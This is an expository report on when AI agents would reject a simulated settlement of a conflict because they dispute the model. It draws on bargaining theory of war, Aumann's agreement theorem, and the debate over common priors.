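# When an AI agent rejects a simulated settlement because it disputes the model

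## What a simulated settlement is and when an agent gains by breaking it

In a simulated settlement, two parties in conflict agree to simulate the fight they would otherwise have, and to divide or award whatever they are fighting over according to the result. Both avoid the losses of a real fight. The idea began in the political science of war as a thought experiment about states and disputed territory, and AI researchers took it up because software agents might be able to carry it out. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) lists several things that machine intelligence may change about conflict, including the ability to model other agents and to make credible commitments. There may be many conflicts to settle, as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that advanced AI agents could worsen existing conflicts, including military ones,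 and introduce new methods of coercion and extortion.

A simulated settlement is open to dispute because the fight it models never takes place, so nobody can check the simulation against the outcome. The agent that does badly in the simulation may conclude that the model was wrong. What that agent does next depends on what it expects to get by fighting, so the analysis starts there. The two agents are A and B, and the prize is worth 1 to each of them. The verdict, s, is the chance of winning that the simulation gives to A. The predicted loser is the agent with the smaller chance or, if a single simulated run decides the matter, the agent that lost the run.

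### Why fighting is wasteful and still happens

Wars are puzzling because both sides lose something by fighting. Whatever division of the spoils a war ends in, both sides would have done better to agree on that division at the start. This puzzle is the central question of *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which gives the example of two players who must split $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20), so any split that gives one player between $31 and $69 and the other the rest leaves both better off than a fight would.

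Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. If A would win with probability p, and fighting costs A and B the amounts c_A and c_B, then fighting is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both prefer any share for A between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and it always exists if fighting costs something, there is one true p, the prize can be divided finely enough, and neither side is risk-seeking. Fearon argues that rational parties can still fail to settle within this range for three reasons.

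One is private information combined with a motive to lie about it. Just before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had the better intelligence service and knew what its reformed army could do. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japan if it told them this, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan.

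Slantchev and Tarar (2009), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reduce the problem to one state that knows whether it is strong or weak and another that must make it an offer without knowing. Suppose the informed state would win a war with probability 0.5 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war costs each side 0.05. An offer of 0.45 guarantees peace. An offer of 0.25 satisfies only a weak opponent but saves the uninformed state 0.20 if accepted. By their formula, the uninformed state does better with the lower offer whenever it puts the chance of facing a strong opponent below two thirds. If the opponent then turns out to be strong, there is a war, even though neither state has made a mistake in reasoning.

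Another reason is that the parties cannot commit to keeping an agreement. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to keep the peace. The same problem arises when one side expects to grow stronger, because it cannot credibly promise not to demand more later.

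The remaining reason is that some prizes may be impossible to divide. Fearon gives the example of which prince should sit on the Spanish throne. He finds this explanation less compelling than the others because the parties can usually add a payment, link the dispute to another one, or take turns. They can also draw lots. Mafia families apparently avoided wars among themselves by allocating construction contracts by lottery.

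Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, took the point about lotteries further. A war over an indivisible territory is like a lottery in which A gets the territory with probability p, B gets it with probability 1 − p, and the fighting destroys part of its value. If the two states instead held a lottery with the same odds and no fighting, both would expect to do better, so agreements that beat fighting exist even when the territory cannot be split. Powell concludes that indivisibility is really a commitment problem. He compares it to binding arbitration, which saves two litigants the cost of going to court but has little to offer if the loser can go to court anyway.

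### Clifton's simulated conflict

Clifton replaced the lottery with a simulator. Two countries dispute a territory worth d to each. The first country would win a war with probability p, and war costs each country c. Each can surrender or fight. In the version with simulated conflict, "fight" means drawing an outcome from a war simulator that both countries trust, in which the first country wins a fraction p of the runs. The first number in each pair below is the first country's payoff.

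| First country | Second country | Payoffs, real conflict | Payoffs, simulated conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| surrenders | surrenders | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| surrenders | fights | 0, d | 0, d |
| fights | surrenders | d, 0 | d, 0 |
| fights | fights | pd − c, (1 − p)d − c | pd, (1 − p)d |

Only the bottom row changes, by exactly c for each country. If the territory is worth 100, the first country has a 0.30 chance of winning, and war costs each country 5, then real war is worth 25 to the first country and 65 to the second, while simulated war is worth 30 and 70. Clifton infers that indivisible stakes no longer explain war between rational parties, which leaves commitment problems and private information as explanations.

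The example assumes that the countries agree on p. Clifton states this assumption and warns later in the same agenda that it is unclear how bargaining would go without it. If the countries disagree on p, each uses its own probability to compute its payoff in the bottom right-hand cell, so the cell no longer has a single meaning.

How the simulation's result is used to allocate the prize matters a good deal. In Clifton's example, a single simulated run awards the whole prize to one agent. I call this the draw form. The obvious alternative is the share form, in which A receives the fraction s and B the rest, without a random draw. Both forms give each agent the same amount on average, but the loser of a draw is left with nothing, whereas a disappointed agent in the share form usually still has part of the prize.

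Suppose that, in the draw form, A fully accepts the simulation, including its 0.30 chance of winning, and loses the run. Honouring the result gives it nothing, while fighting still offers a 0.30 chance of winning at a cost of 0.05, and so is worth 0.25. A therefore gains by fighting even though it doesn't dispute the model, as does any loser in the draw form whose chance of winning exceeds its cost. For neither side to gain by fighting after a loss, A's cost must be at least p and B's at least 1 − p, so the two costs must add up to at least the value of the prize. Conflicts that destructive are possible but not the general case, and in all others the draw form needs something from outside to hold the loser to its word. For the Mafia families, that may have been the prospect of many more contracts.

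In the share form, an agent that accepts the model has no reason to break the settlement. A can keep 0.30 and B can keep 0.70, and each would expect the same share from fighting, minus its losses from the fight. Either agent would expect to gain by fighting only if its beliefs differed from the verdict.

### Three reasons to renege

Reneging means refusing to honour the verdict once it is known, and fighting or threatening to fight. One reason to renege is having lost the draw. This reason has little to do with the quality of the simulation, because an agent that has just lost everything would fight with a 0.30 chance of winning as readily as with a 0.40 chance.

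An agent may also want to break a settlement because power has changed, even if nobody is mistaken or disagrees about anything. Suppose A takes its 0.30 in the share form, and two years later its forces have grown so much that it would win half the time. Fighting is now worth 0.45 to A, so A can want to reopen the settlement even if it accepts that the verdict was accurate when it was made. If B sees the change coming, it may prefer to fight before A has grown. Powell shows that this must happen between patient states that keep dividing a stream of benefits if the coming shift in the odds, multiplied by the part of the prize that fighting would leave intact, exceeds the part that fighting would destroy. If war destroys a tenth of the prize, a shift of a little over eleven percentage points is enough.

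The rest of this report concerns disputes about the model, in which an agent concludes that the simulation got the conflict wrong, perhaps because it left out a weapon or gave too much weight to numbers and too little to speed. In these cases, the balance of power has not changed and no agent has lost a run through bad luck. The share form is well suited to studying them because, while the balance of power stays the same, only a dispute about the model could make an agent break the settlement.

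### How wrong the verdict must look before an agent fights

Disagreeing with the verdict is not enough to make fighting pay. Write p_A for what A believes its own chance of winning to be, once it has seen the verdict and taken from it whatever it is going to take. Write p_B for what B believes about the same thing, that is, about A's chance. A compares two amounts:

- honouring the verdict gives A the share s;
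- fighting gives A, by its own estimate, p_A − c_A.

So A honours the verdict if s is at least p_A − c_A. B makes the matching comparison between 1 − s and (1 − p_B) − c_B, and it honours the verdict if s is at most p_B + c_B. The verdict survives when both conditions hold:

p_A − c_A ≤ s ≤ p_B + c_B

This is the survival band, the range of verdicts that neither agent gains by rejecting, given what each believes afterwards. It is Fearon's bargaining range with each agent's own belief in place of the shared p. Like his simplest case, it assumes risk-neutral agents. Risk-averse agents would accept a somewhat wider range of verdicts, because they prefer a certain share to a gamble.

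Let each agent's cost of fighting be 0.05 and the verdict 0.30, and suppose B accepts the verdict, so p_B is also 0.30. If A thinks its real chance of winning is 0.33, it believes the simulation has given it 0.03 too little. A may complain, but it still honours the verdict, because fighting is worth only 0.33 − 0.05 = 0.28 to it, less than the 0.30 it already has.

Now suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.40. By that estimate, fighting is worth 0.35, more than the 0.30 A gets from the settlement, so A reneges. If the simulation was right, A has given up 0.30 for something worth 0.25, and B also loses 0.05.

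The change between those two cases is gradual, and a few values in between show something that is easy to overlook.

| A's belief about its chance | Worth of fighting to A | Survival band | Fate of the verdict 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.35 | holds |
| 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.28 to 0.35 | holds |
| 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.33 to 0.35 | fails, though 0.34 would hold |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.35 only | fails, though 0.35 would hold |
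| 0.45 | 0.40 | none | fails, as would any other |

At 0.38 the verdict fails, but peace is still possible because B would rather give up 0.34 than fight. Rejecting the verdict can therefore reopen bargaining, and an agent that only pretends to believe 0.38 may be hoping for this. At 0.45 there is no division that both would honour. This happens whenever p_A exceeds p_B by more than the two costs combined, here 0.10. In Fearon's extreme case, both players in the $100 game are certain of victory, so each demands at least $80 and no split can satisfy both.

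The literature on war has names for these two kinds of failure. Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, call a country optimistic about a fixed settlement if, on its own information, it prefers war to that settlement. If both countries do, there is mutual optimism. When the parties can still bargain over terms, Fey and Ramsay use that term only if no division would satisfy both. In the rows for 0.38 and 0.40, the optimism is unilateral. The settlement breaks even though B thinks the simulation was exactly right.

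An agent tolerates an apparent error up to the size of its own cost of fighting, so a simulated settlement is more stable when fighting would do more damage. This cost is measured relative to the value of the prize, as Fearon points out about his c_A and c_B. If the damage from fighting stays the same while the prize doubles in value, each cost is halved and the band narrows. So a simulation has to be most convincing when the most is at stake, unless bigger prizes also bring bigger wars, which they often will.

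B does not observe p_A, and Clifton notes that the costs are likely to be private as well, so B cannot work out where A's edge of the band lies. B knows the verdict and hears the complaint, but has to guess whether A is at 0.33 or 0.40.

### Where the beliefs come from

The band takes p_A and p_B as given. Most of the argument over disputed verdicts is about how far apart p_A and p_B can be after both agents have seen the same simulation, and it uses four terms from the theory of rational belief.

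A prior is the set of probabilities an agent holds before it receives its evidence. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* describes the standard picture, in which an agent's belief at any moment is its prior restricted to the possibilities that its evidence leaves open. Suppose the outcome of the fight between A and B depends on whether B's jammer can blind A's drones. A working jammer passes a certain field trial nine times in ten, and a dud passes it three times in ten. Two agents can both reason correctly from a single pass and still disagree. One whose prior gave the jammer an even chance of working will raise that chance to 0.75, and one that began at 0.20 will raise it to about 0.43.

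Private information is evidence about strength or costs that one agent has and the other lacks. If both agents start with a probability estimate of 0.50 and B runs the field trial in secret, B's estimate rises to 0.75 while A's stays at 0.50.

The agents in that last case have a common prior, which means that their beliefs differ only because their evidence differs. A would believe 0.75 too if it had watched the trial. The agents who ended at 0.75 and 0.43 after watching the same trial do not have a common prior. Theorists have long disagreed about whether rational agents must have one. Hanson (2006) reports that some think a common prior follows once it is common knowledge that everyone is rational, since they hold that two rational agents who have seen the same things ought to believe the same things. Hanson adds that others are not persuaded.

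A fact is common knowledge between A and B if both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. This is a stronger condition than both knowing it. If the operator of the simulator sends the verdict to A and B in separate sealed messages, both know it once they have opened them, but A cannot be sure that B has done so. If the operator instead reads the verdict aloud with both present, it becomes common knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, Stephen Schiffer, Robert Aumann and Gilbert Harman each independently defined the concept in the 1970s. The difference matters in a simulated settlement because A may draw different conclusions from B's silence depending on whether A knows that B has seen the verdict.

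Whether A ends up at 0.33 or 0.40 thus depends partly on evidence and partly on priors, and there are four views on what happens to the verdict. The first is that rational agents cannot keep disagreeing once each knows what the other believes, so an honest dispute about the model will end. The second is that they can, because they started from different priors and seeing the same simulation may not bring their beliefs close enough together. The third is that the predicted loser will reject the verdict even if both agents are rational, because one optimistic agent is enough to start a fight. The fourth is that the dispute doesn't matter if both agents committed themselves before the simulation ran, because then neither can act on its objection.

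## The case that rational agents cannot keep disputing the verdict

Suppose the simulation gives A a 0.30 chance of winning, and A objects that its real chance is 0.40. A must have some reason for this, perhaps a field trial that B never saw, so B can learn about the conflict from the objection. A can learn from B in the same way, because if B hears the objection and keeps its own estimate, B probably has evidence that A lacks. On this view, A's claim that the model erred is one more piece of evidence, and once both agents have taken all such evidence into account, they have nothing left to dispute. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage that Econlib quotes, argue that a person's opinion summarises everything that person knows, and does so well enough to remove any disagreement that comes from differing information.

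### Aumann's theorem

The argument goes back to Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities are equal, even if they are based on quite different information. Aumann published the result "with some diffidence" because he considered it mathematically trivial once the framework was in place.

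The framework is a list of possible states of the world, which each agent's information divides into groups. An agent learns which group the true state belongs to but cannot tell the states within that group apart. Aumann's example has four equally likely states and can be adapted to describe a dispute between A and B over a verdict of 0.50.

| State | Who would win | What A knows | What B knows |
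|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the true state) | B | it is 1, 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 2 | A | it is 1, 2 or 3 | it is 1 or 2 |
| 3 | A | it is 1, 2 or 3 | it is 3 or 4 |
| 4 | B | it is 4 | it is 3 or 4 |

A would win in two of the three states it considers possible, so it puts its chance at 2/3. B puts A's chance at 1/2. If fighting lowers each agent's payoff by 0.05, A expects about 0.62 from fighting and will reject a verdict that gives it 0.50.

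A knows B's number because it is 1/2 in every state, and B knows A's number because B can tell that A is in the group with three states. But A cannot rule out state 3, and in state 3 B would not know whether A's number was 2/3 or 0. So A is not sure that B knows A's number. Although both agents know both numbers, the numbers are not common knowledge, so their disagreement is consistent with the theorem.

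The proof uses M, the smallest set of states that contains the true one and does not split any of either agent's groups. Whatever is common knowledge holds throughout M. So if it is common knowledge that A's probability for the event is q_A, then A has that probability in every one of its groups inside M. Those groups make up M, so the probability of the event given M is an average of A's probabilities in them, which is q_A. If B's probability q_B is also common knowledge, the same reasoning shows that the probability given M is q_B. With a common prior, the probability given M is the same for both agents, so q_A = q_B.

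In the example, M contains all four states. A's number is 2/3 in three of them and 0 in the fourth, so its average is 1/2, the same as B's number. If A's number had been the same in all four states, it would have had to be 1/2.

### Announcing probabilities in turn

Aumann's theorem applies to agents whose probabilities are already common knowledge. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed how agents can get there. If they have a common prior and finite information, they only need to take turns announcing their current probabilities and revising them. After finitely many turns they will agree. With the four states above, the exchange goes like this:

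1. B announces 1/2. It would do so in any state, so A learns nothing.
2. A announces 2/3. In state 4 it would have announced 0, so state 4 is now out of the question for both.
3. B announces 1/2 again. In state 3, B would now have known that the state was 3 and announced that A was certain to win. A can therefore rule out state 3.
4. A is down to states 1 and 2, and announces 1/2.

A changed its mind because B repeated a number A had already heard. Fighting is now worth 0.45 to A, less than its share of 0.50, so A honours the verdict.

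Real exchanges may take longer, since an agent cannot tell from the other's number how much evidence supports it. Aumann imagines two people who have each tossed the same coin of unknown bias and who estimate the chance of heads on the next toss as 2/3 and 1/3. If each knows the other has tossed only once, they infer one head and one tail and settle on 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also announce 2/3. If neither knows how often the other has tossed, each may give more weight to their own tosses, and they will need further rounds. Similarly, A's 0.40 could be based on one field trial or fifty.

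These exchanges can look deadlocked. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that, for any number n, there is a case in which two rational agents repeat the same conflicting probabilities for n − 1 steps and agree on the next. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite series of announcements could be the start of a rational exchange. The one condition is that when an agent announces complete certainty, the other must agree at once. One of their examples runs 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 1/4, 3/4, 3/4. A long dispute over a verdict therefore doesn't show that either agent is irrational. This makes the position harder to refute, but also hard to test, because agents that have argued for a thousand rounds might still agree in the next.

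Agents who agree with each other may still reject the verdict. Suppose B knows nothing about the conflict beyond the verdict of 0.30, while A also knows of a weapon that the simulation left out. If A honestly announces 0.40, B should move to 0.40 as well. The survival band then runs from 0.35 to 0.45, which excludes the verdict. Both agents now believe that the model erred, and A would gain by fighting unless B gives it a larger share. But because they agree on the odds, there is a range of divisions that both prefer to a fight. The argument therefore supports a peaceful division of the prize, though not necessarily the one that the simulation produced.

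Agents can also agree without learning much. In an example from a forum review of *We Can't Disagree Forever*, Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in secret and estimate the chance that their results match. Both announce 1/6 whatever they rolled, so they agree immediately, although they could have found the answer by naming their rolls. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that such cases are rare. In the review's next example, the dice are slightly uneven, so each roll leads to a different estimate and an exact announcement reveals the roll. This helps agents agree, but it is a problem for agents in conflict, because A may need to keep its plan secret, as Japan did in 1904. If B knows which figure A would announce under each possible plan, it can infer the plan from an exact figure.

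### Why rejecting a verdict resembles a bet

Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, prove a related result that depends on what agents are willing to do, so the agents don't have to announce anything. They ask whether a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop should use it to speculate. Their no-trade theorem concerns traders who are not risk-seeking, who have already made every trade that could benefit them all, and who agree on how to interpret evidence. Each then receives private information. If it is common knowledge that a proposed trade is feasible and that everyone finds it acceptable, then nobody expects to gain from it. The only remaining motive to trade would be to win a bet, and another trader's willingness to take the other side is a sign that the bet is bad.

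A fight over a verdict has much the same structure. Suppose the verdict gives A 0.30 and B 0.70, and fighting uses up 0.05 of each side's payoff. By fighting, A stakes its 0.30 against B's 0.70. If A wins, it ends up 0.65 better off than under the verdict and B ends up 0.75 worse off. If B wins, A ends up 0.35 worse off and B 0.25 better off. Either way, they lose 0.10 between them. A should want this bet only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 0.35, and B only if it thinks A's chance is below 0.25. If both are eager to fight, each has reason to wonder what evidence the other has.

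### Fey and Ramsay's dice game

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, apply this reasoning to war and introduce it with a game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. Each then decides whether to play, without knowing what the other has decided. If both agree, the player with the higher number gains 1, the other loses 1, and a tie gives both 0. Each player also loses a small amount, less than 1/6, when both agree to play. If either declines, both get 0.

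If Alice thinks only about her own die, she will play on a 4 or higher. A 4 beats three of Bob's possible numbers and loses to two, for an average gain of 1/6, which more than covers the cost. On a 3 she would lose on average.

But Bob can reason in the same way, so he won't play on a 3 or lower either. If the game goes ahead, Bob has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can only tie or lose. She should decline on a 4, and so should Bob. Now the game goes ahead only if Bob has a 5 or a 6, so a 5 can't win either. If both play only on a 6, they are certain to tie, and each pays the cost for nothing. So neither agrees to play, whatever the dice show, even though a player with a 6 cannot lose.

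The rolls stand for private information about troops, allies or weapons. Fey and Ramsay prove a general result about war under these assumptions:

- the two sides have a common prior and draw every conclusion that their information allows;
- war costs each side something;
- war is a public event, so it is common knowledge when it happens;
- war happens only if both sides stand firm, and either can choose a settlement instead;
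- the terms of the settlement may depend on the underlying facts, but not on how the two sides behaved in the crisis.

Under these conditions there is no equilibrium in which the two sides go to war. The proof resembles Aumann's. In every state where war would happen, both sides must expect at least as much from war as from the settlement. Because war is public, each side's groups of states exactly fill the set of states where war happens, so the same must hold on average over the whole set. War would then have to be worth at least as much to the two sides together as the settlement. This is impossible, because their chances of winning sum to 1, their shares in the settlement also sum to 1, and war brings losses.

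Fey and Ramsay compare this to two countries with a hot line. If it is common knowledge that they are about to fight, at least one of them will want to call with a proposal that the other will accept. They contrast this with a war that follows a rejected final offer. The country that made the offer learns from the rejection that its opponent is strong. By then it would rather settle, but it has no chance to. Such a war starts from private information, but only one side is optimistic at the last moment.

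The theorem covers any fixed division of the prize, so the simulation that produces the verdict doesn't need to be accurate. Suppose a verdict gives A 5% of the prize, and both agents know that A would win nine fights out of ten. A would much rather fight, but B would not, and under Fey and Ramsay's rules B's refusal is enough to keep the peace. Slantchev and Tarar object to this power to impose terms on an opponent who finds them worse than war. Fey and Ramsay chose the assumption deliberately, to isolate mutual optimism from other causes, and they accept that wars can start when only one side is optimistic. Their result therefore protects a verdict when war requires both agents to choose it, but not when one agent can attack alone.

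### How many messages agreement takes

Agents that are bound to agree eventually could still fight first if reaching agreement takes too long. Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* proves a limit on how many messages they need. If two honest, rational agents with a common prior take turns announcing their estimates, then after at most 1/(δε²) messages their estimates will be within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ. The limit does not depend on how much the agents know.

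A and B need only approximate agreement. If each would lose 0.05 by fighting, some division will satisfy both once their estimates are within 0.10 of each other. To be 90 percent sure of getting that close, they need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages, and to be 99 percent sure they need at most 10,000. If each would lose only 0.005 by fighting, 90 percent certainty could take 100,000 messages.

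The proof measures how informative an agent's estimate is by averaging its square over all the states that the prior allows. This average rises when the agent learns something, and it cannot exceed 1. As long as the probability that the agents' estimates differ by more than ε is at least δ, each message raises the average by more than δε², so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Aaronson also shows that two-bit messages meaning only "high", "medium" or "low" are enough. His limit on the number of these messages is about 3,000 times greater, but in the 1,000-message case they still total less than a megabyte.

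The guarantee is about probabilities under the prior, so the agents may stay far apart in some states. It also doesn't ensure that what they agree on is accurate. If their common prior is badly wrong about drones, they can agree on the wrong odds within 1,000 messages.

Computation is a bigger obstacle. An agent that reasons about n yes-or-no facts may have to consider 2ⁿ states before it can send its first message. Aaronson gives a procedure in which agents with limited computing power sample possible states and add noise to their messages, so that nobody could tell their conversation from one between ideal reasoners. The amount of computation doesn't depend on n, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is already a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. Aaronson says the procedure is not practical. He also reports Hanson's result about agents that cannot compute everything their evidence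 implies. Under certain assumptions, if two such agents knowingly disagree about the odds, they must also disagree about something that does not depend on the state of the world. A lasting dispute about a simulation could therefore be a dispute about a calculation, which more evidence about weapons or troops would not settle.

### What the argument needs from the agents

Aaronson points out that these exchanges differ from ordinary arguments. Suppose Bob puts the chance of some event at 5 percent and Alice tells him she puts it at 90. If they have a common prior and trust each other, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 percent on average. By the same reasoning, when A announces 0.40, A should expect B to reply with 0.40 on average. If A expects B to stay near 0.30 whatever it hears, then A does not believe the conditions for agreement hold.

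One of those conditions is honesty. If B suspects that A announced 0.40 to get a better share, B has less reason to revise its own estimate. This problem affects the no-trade theorem and Fey and Ramsay's result less, because they rely on a willingness to bet or fight, which is hard to fake.

They do require close attention to what the rival's choice reveals, and it is easy to give this too little thought. Milgrom and Stokey illustrate this with a bet between two agents, which can be recast as a dispute over a verdict of 0.50. One of five signals occurs, and each agent learns only roughly which one. The second and third columns give the joint probability of each signal and each outcome.

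| Signal | A would win | B would win | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 (the true signal) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5 | 4 or 5 |

A knows that the signal is 3 or 4, so it puts its chance of winning at 2/3. B knows that the signal is 2 or 3 and also puts its own chance of winning at 2/3. If fighting costs each of them 0.05, both want to fight.

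A more careful A would ask whether B's willingness to fight is a warning. If the signal is 3, B thinks its chance of winning is 2/3, and if it is 4, B thinks its chance is 5/9. B would fight in both cases, so A learns nothing and still fights. B reasons the same way, so they go to war after each has considered the other's position.

With signal 1, B would know it was likely to lose and would refuse to fight. So if A knew that the signal was 1 or 2 and saw B willing to fight, A could infer signal 2, which favours B, and should refuse. By the same logic, B should refuse when it knows that the signal is 4 or 5. A can therefore infer from B's willingness to fight that the signal is 3, where the odds are even and a fight is pure waste. B reaches the same conclusion from A's willingness, and both accept the verdict.

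Serena (2019), in *A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism*, studies agents that neglect a connection of this kind, between how strong the rival is and how a war against it would go. Suppose two agents each hold resources worth either 100 or nothing, with equal probability. The winner of a war takes everything, less a cost of 5. Agents with equal resources each win half the time, and a rich agent beats a poor one nine times in ten. Averaged over both kinds of rival, a rich agent wins 70 percent of its wars, and the average spoils are 145. If it multiplies these figures, it values war at 101.5, slightly more than the 100 it already has. But the larger spoils come from rich rivals, which it beats only half the time. Accounting for this lowers the value of war to 91.5. If two rich agents meet and both make this mistake, each prefers war to peace.

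Serena proves that the mistake always makes war look better than it is, provided that an agent's chance of winning rises with its own strength and the spoils rise with its rival's. The error is proportionally smaller if the agent neglects only part of the connection. In this example, an agent would have to neglect more than 85 percent of it before it preferred war. The error disappears when the prize has a fixed value, as in the simulated settlements considered so far, because the spoils are the same whoever the rival is. It could return if the winner also seized the loser's computing power.

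The agents must also trust each other's reasoning. Aumann notes that even people who respect each other's acumen may suspect each other of systematic bias. If A thinks that B accepts the simulation only because B likes the result, B's acceptance is weak evidence to A that the simulation was right.

Fey and Ramsay show that war by mutual optimism remains impossible even if the two sides are biased in that they sometimes ignore bad news or fail to notice what the absence of a signal implies. Their proof assumes that each side always considers the true state possible. It also assumes that each side's errors are "nested", which means that for any two situations, either the sets of states it considers possible don't overlap or one contains the other.

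Fey and Ramsay give an example of what can happen when agents process information badly. A country would win a war in the second of three situations and lose in the first and third. In each losing situation, it rules out the other losing one but not the second, so it puts its chance of winning at 0.60. Its rival knows only that one of the three has occurred and puts the country's chance at about 0.43. If the settlement is an even split and war costs each side 0.05, both prefer to fight. Fey and Ramsay prove that errors like these are formally equivalent to a difference in priors. For any model in which agents with a common prior process their information badly, there is another with the same incentives in which they reason perfectly but start from different beliefs.

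## The case that different starting beliefs keep the dispute alive

Agents with different priors can keep disagreeing even if they reason without error and repeatedly tell each other their probabilities. Suppose A and B have pooled all their evidence, and A still puts its chance of winning at 0.6 while B puts A's chance at 0.4. When A repeats its number, B learns only that A started with a different prior, which B already knew. The exchanges that Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis describe end in agreement because the announcements reveal evidence, but A and B have no evidence left to reveal.

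### War between states with different priors

Smith (1998), in *Fighting Battles, Winning Wars*, models war as a series of battles instead of a single random draw. A nation wins by gradually wearing down its opponent's capacity to resist, though the losing side often surrenders first. Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, add bargaining to this kind of war and give the two nations different prior beliefs about which would win if they fought to the end. These differing beliefs are one of the basic causes of war in the model.

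A simple model shows how different beliefs could start a war and how fighting could bring those beliefs closer together. Suppose a side wins the war once it has won three more battles than its opponent. If A thinks it has a 0.534 chance of winning each battle and B thinks A's chance is 0.466, they put A's chance of winning the war at 0.60 and 0.40. They differ by 20 percentage points about the war but by less than 7 about each battle. Now suppose each holds its estimate as firmly as if it had already watched 20 battles, and they then fight 20 battles and win ten each. Both estimates of A's chance in a battle move halfway to 0.5, and the disagreement about the war shrinks to about 10 percentage points. If each side would lose 5% of the value of what is in dispute by fighting on, there is now a division that both would accept.

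Smith and Stam's results fit this account. In their model, a later dispute is less likely to lead to fighting after a long war than after a short one. If fighting does break out, the longer and costlier the previous war was, the shorter the new one is likely to be.

A simulated settlement replaces real battles with simulated ones. A real defeat is evidence for both nations, whatever they think of each other's theories, but a simulated defeat is evidence to the loser only to the extent that the loser already believes the simulator resembles the war. An agent that starts out believing the simulator undervalues drones can watch its drones lose a thousand simulated battles and hardly change its mind.

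### Fey and Ramsay's objection

Fey and Ramsay (2005), in *The Common Priors Assumption*, object that different priors don't explain anything. They compare the argument to a claim that "nations fight wars because they like to". A theorist who assumes a common prior has to say what each side knew and why their beliefs diverged, whereas one who assumes different priors simply assumes the disagreement.

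Fey and Ramsay also deny that different priors are needed. Smith and Stam describe two countries that watch a new weapon in someone else's war and draw different conclusions because they differ in how they "think the world works". Fey and Ramsay reproduce this disagreement with a common prior. Their example has six equally likely states, and each country's history, advisers and training determine which states it can tell apart.

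| State | Who would win | Did the weapon work abroad? | What A knows | What B knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | yes | it is 1 | it is 1 or 3 |
| 2 (the true state) | A | yes | it is 2 or 6 | it is 2, 5 or 6 |
| 3 | B | no | it is 3, 4 or 5 | it is 1 or 3 |
| 4 | B | no | it is 3, 4 or 5 | it is 4 |
| 5 | B | yes | it is 3, 4 or 5 | it is 2, 5 or 6 |
| 6 | B | yes | it is 2 or 6 | it is 2, 5 or 6 |

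Both countries know that the weapon worked, but A puts its chance of winning at 1/2 and B puts A's chance at 1/3. If both then learn that the state is not 6, A becomes certain that it would win, while B's estimate of A's chance rises only to 1/2. This triples the gap between them. In another of Fey and Ramsay's examples, both countries start at 1/3, and after they learn the same fact, one moves to 1/2 and the other stays at 1/3. So a wider gap between A and B after a verdict doesn't prove that they have different priors.

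However, one honest message would end the disagreement in the table. If A truthfully announces 1/2, B can rule out state 5, because A would have announced 0 in that state. That leaves states 2 and 6, so B also moves to 1/2. Fey and Ramsay accept that Aumann's result still applies in such a model. Their example therefore explains why agents might disagree before they talk, but not why they would keep disagreeing once they know each other's numbers.

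In their reply, *Divergent Beliefs in “Bargaining and the Nature of War”* (2006), Smith and Stam defend different priors as a useful way to study how rational actors with divergent beliefs might settle their disagreements during a war. This is a fair answer to the question of what follows from a disagreement, but a weak one to the question of where it came from. What happens to a disputed verdict is mostly a question of the first kind. But the origin of the disagreement matters too, because an agent that discovers why its starting belief was 0.6 may find that it has no good reason to keep it.

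### Whether rational agents must share a prior

Fey and Ramsay ask what different priors could be if not differences in information, since education, culture and experience all count as information. They cite Aumann's 1998 argument that a common prior is the right assumption if the agents are rational and their differing world views come from experience.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists have been so reluctant to let priors differ. Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty derives both a person's utilities and their probabilities from that person's own choices. Economists readily accept that one person likes apples and another likes pears, but most of their models don't allow two people with the same evidence to differ about the chance of rain. Fey and Ramsay report that Morris grants that the common prior has the advantage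 of isolating the effects of information, but he doesn't think that every problem in economics is about information. The blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* objects that calling an event unlikely means something different from saying that one cares little about it, so the freedom to vary utilities doesn't automatically extend to probabilities.

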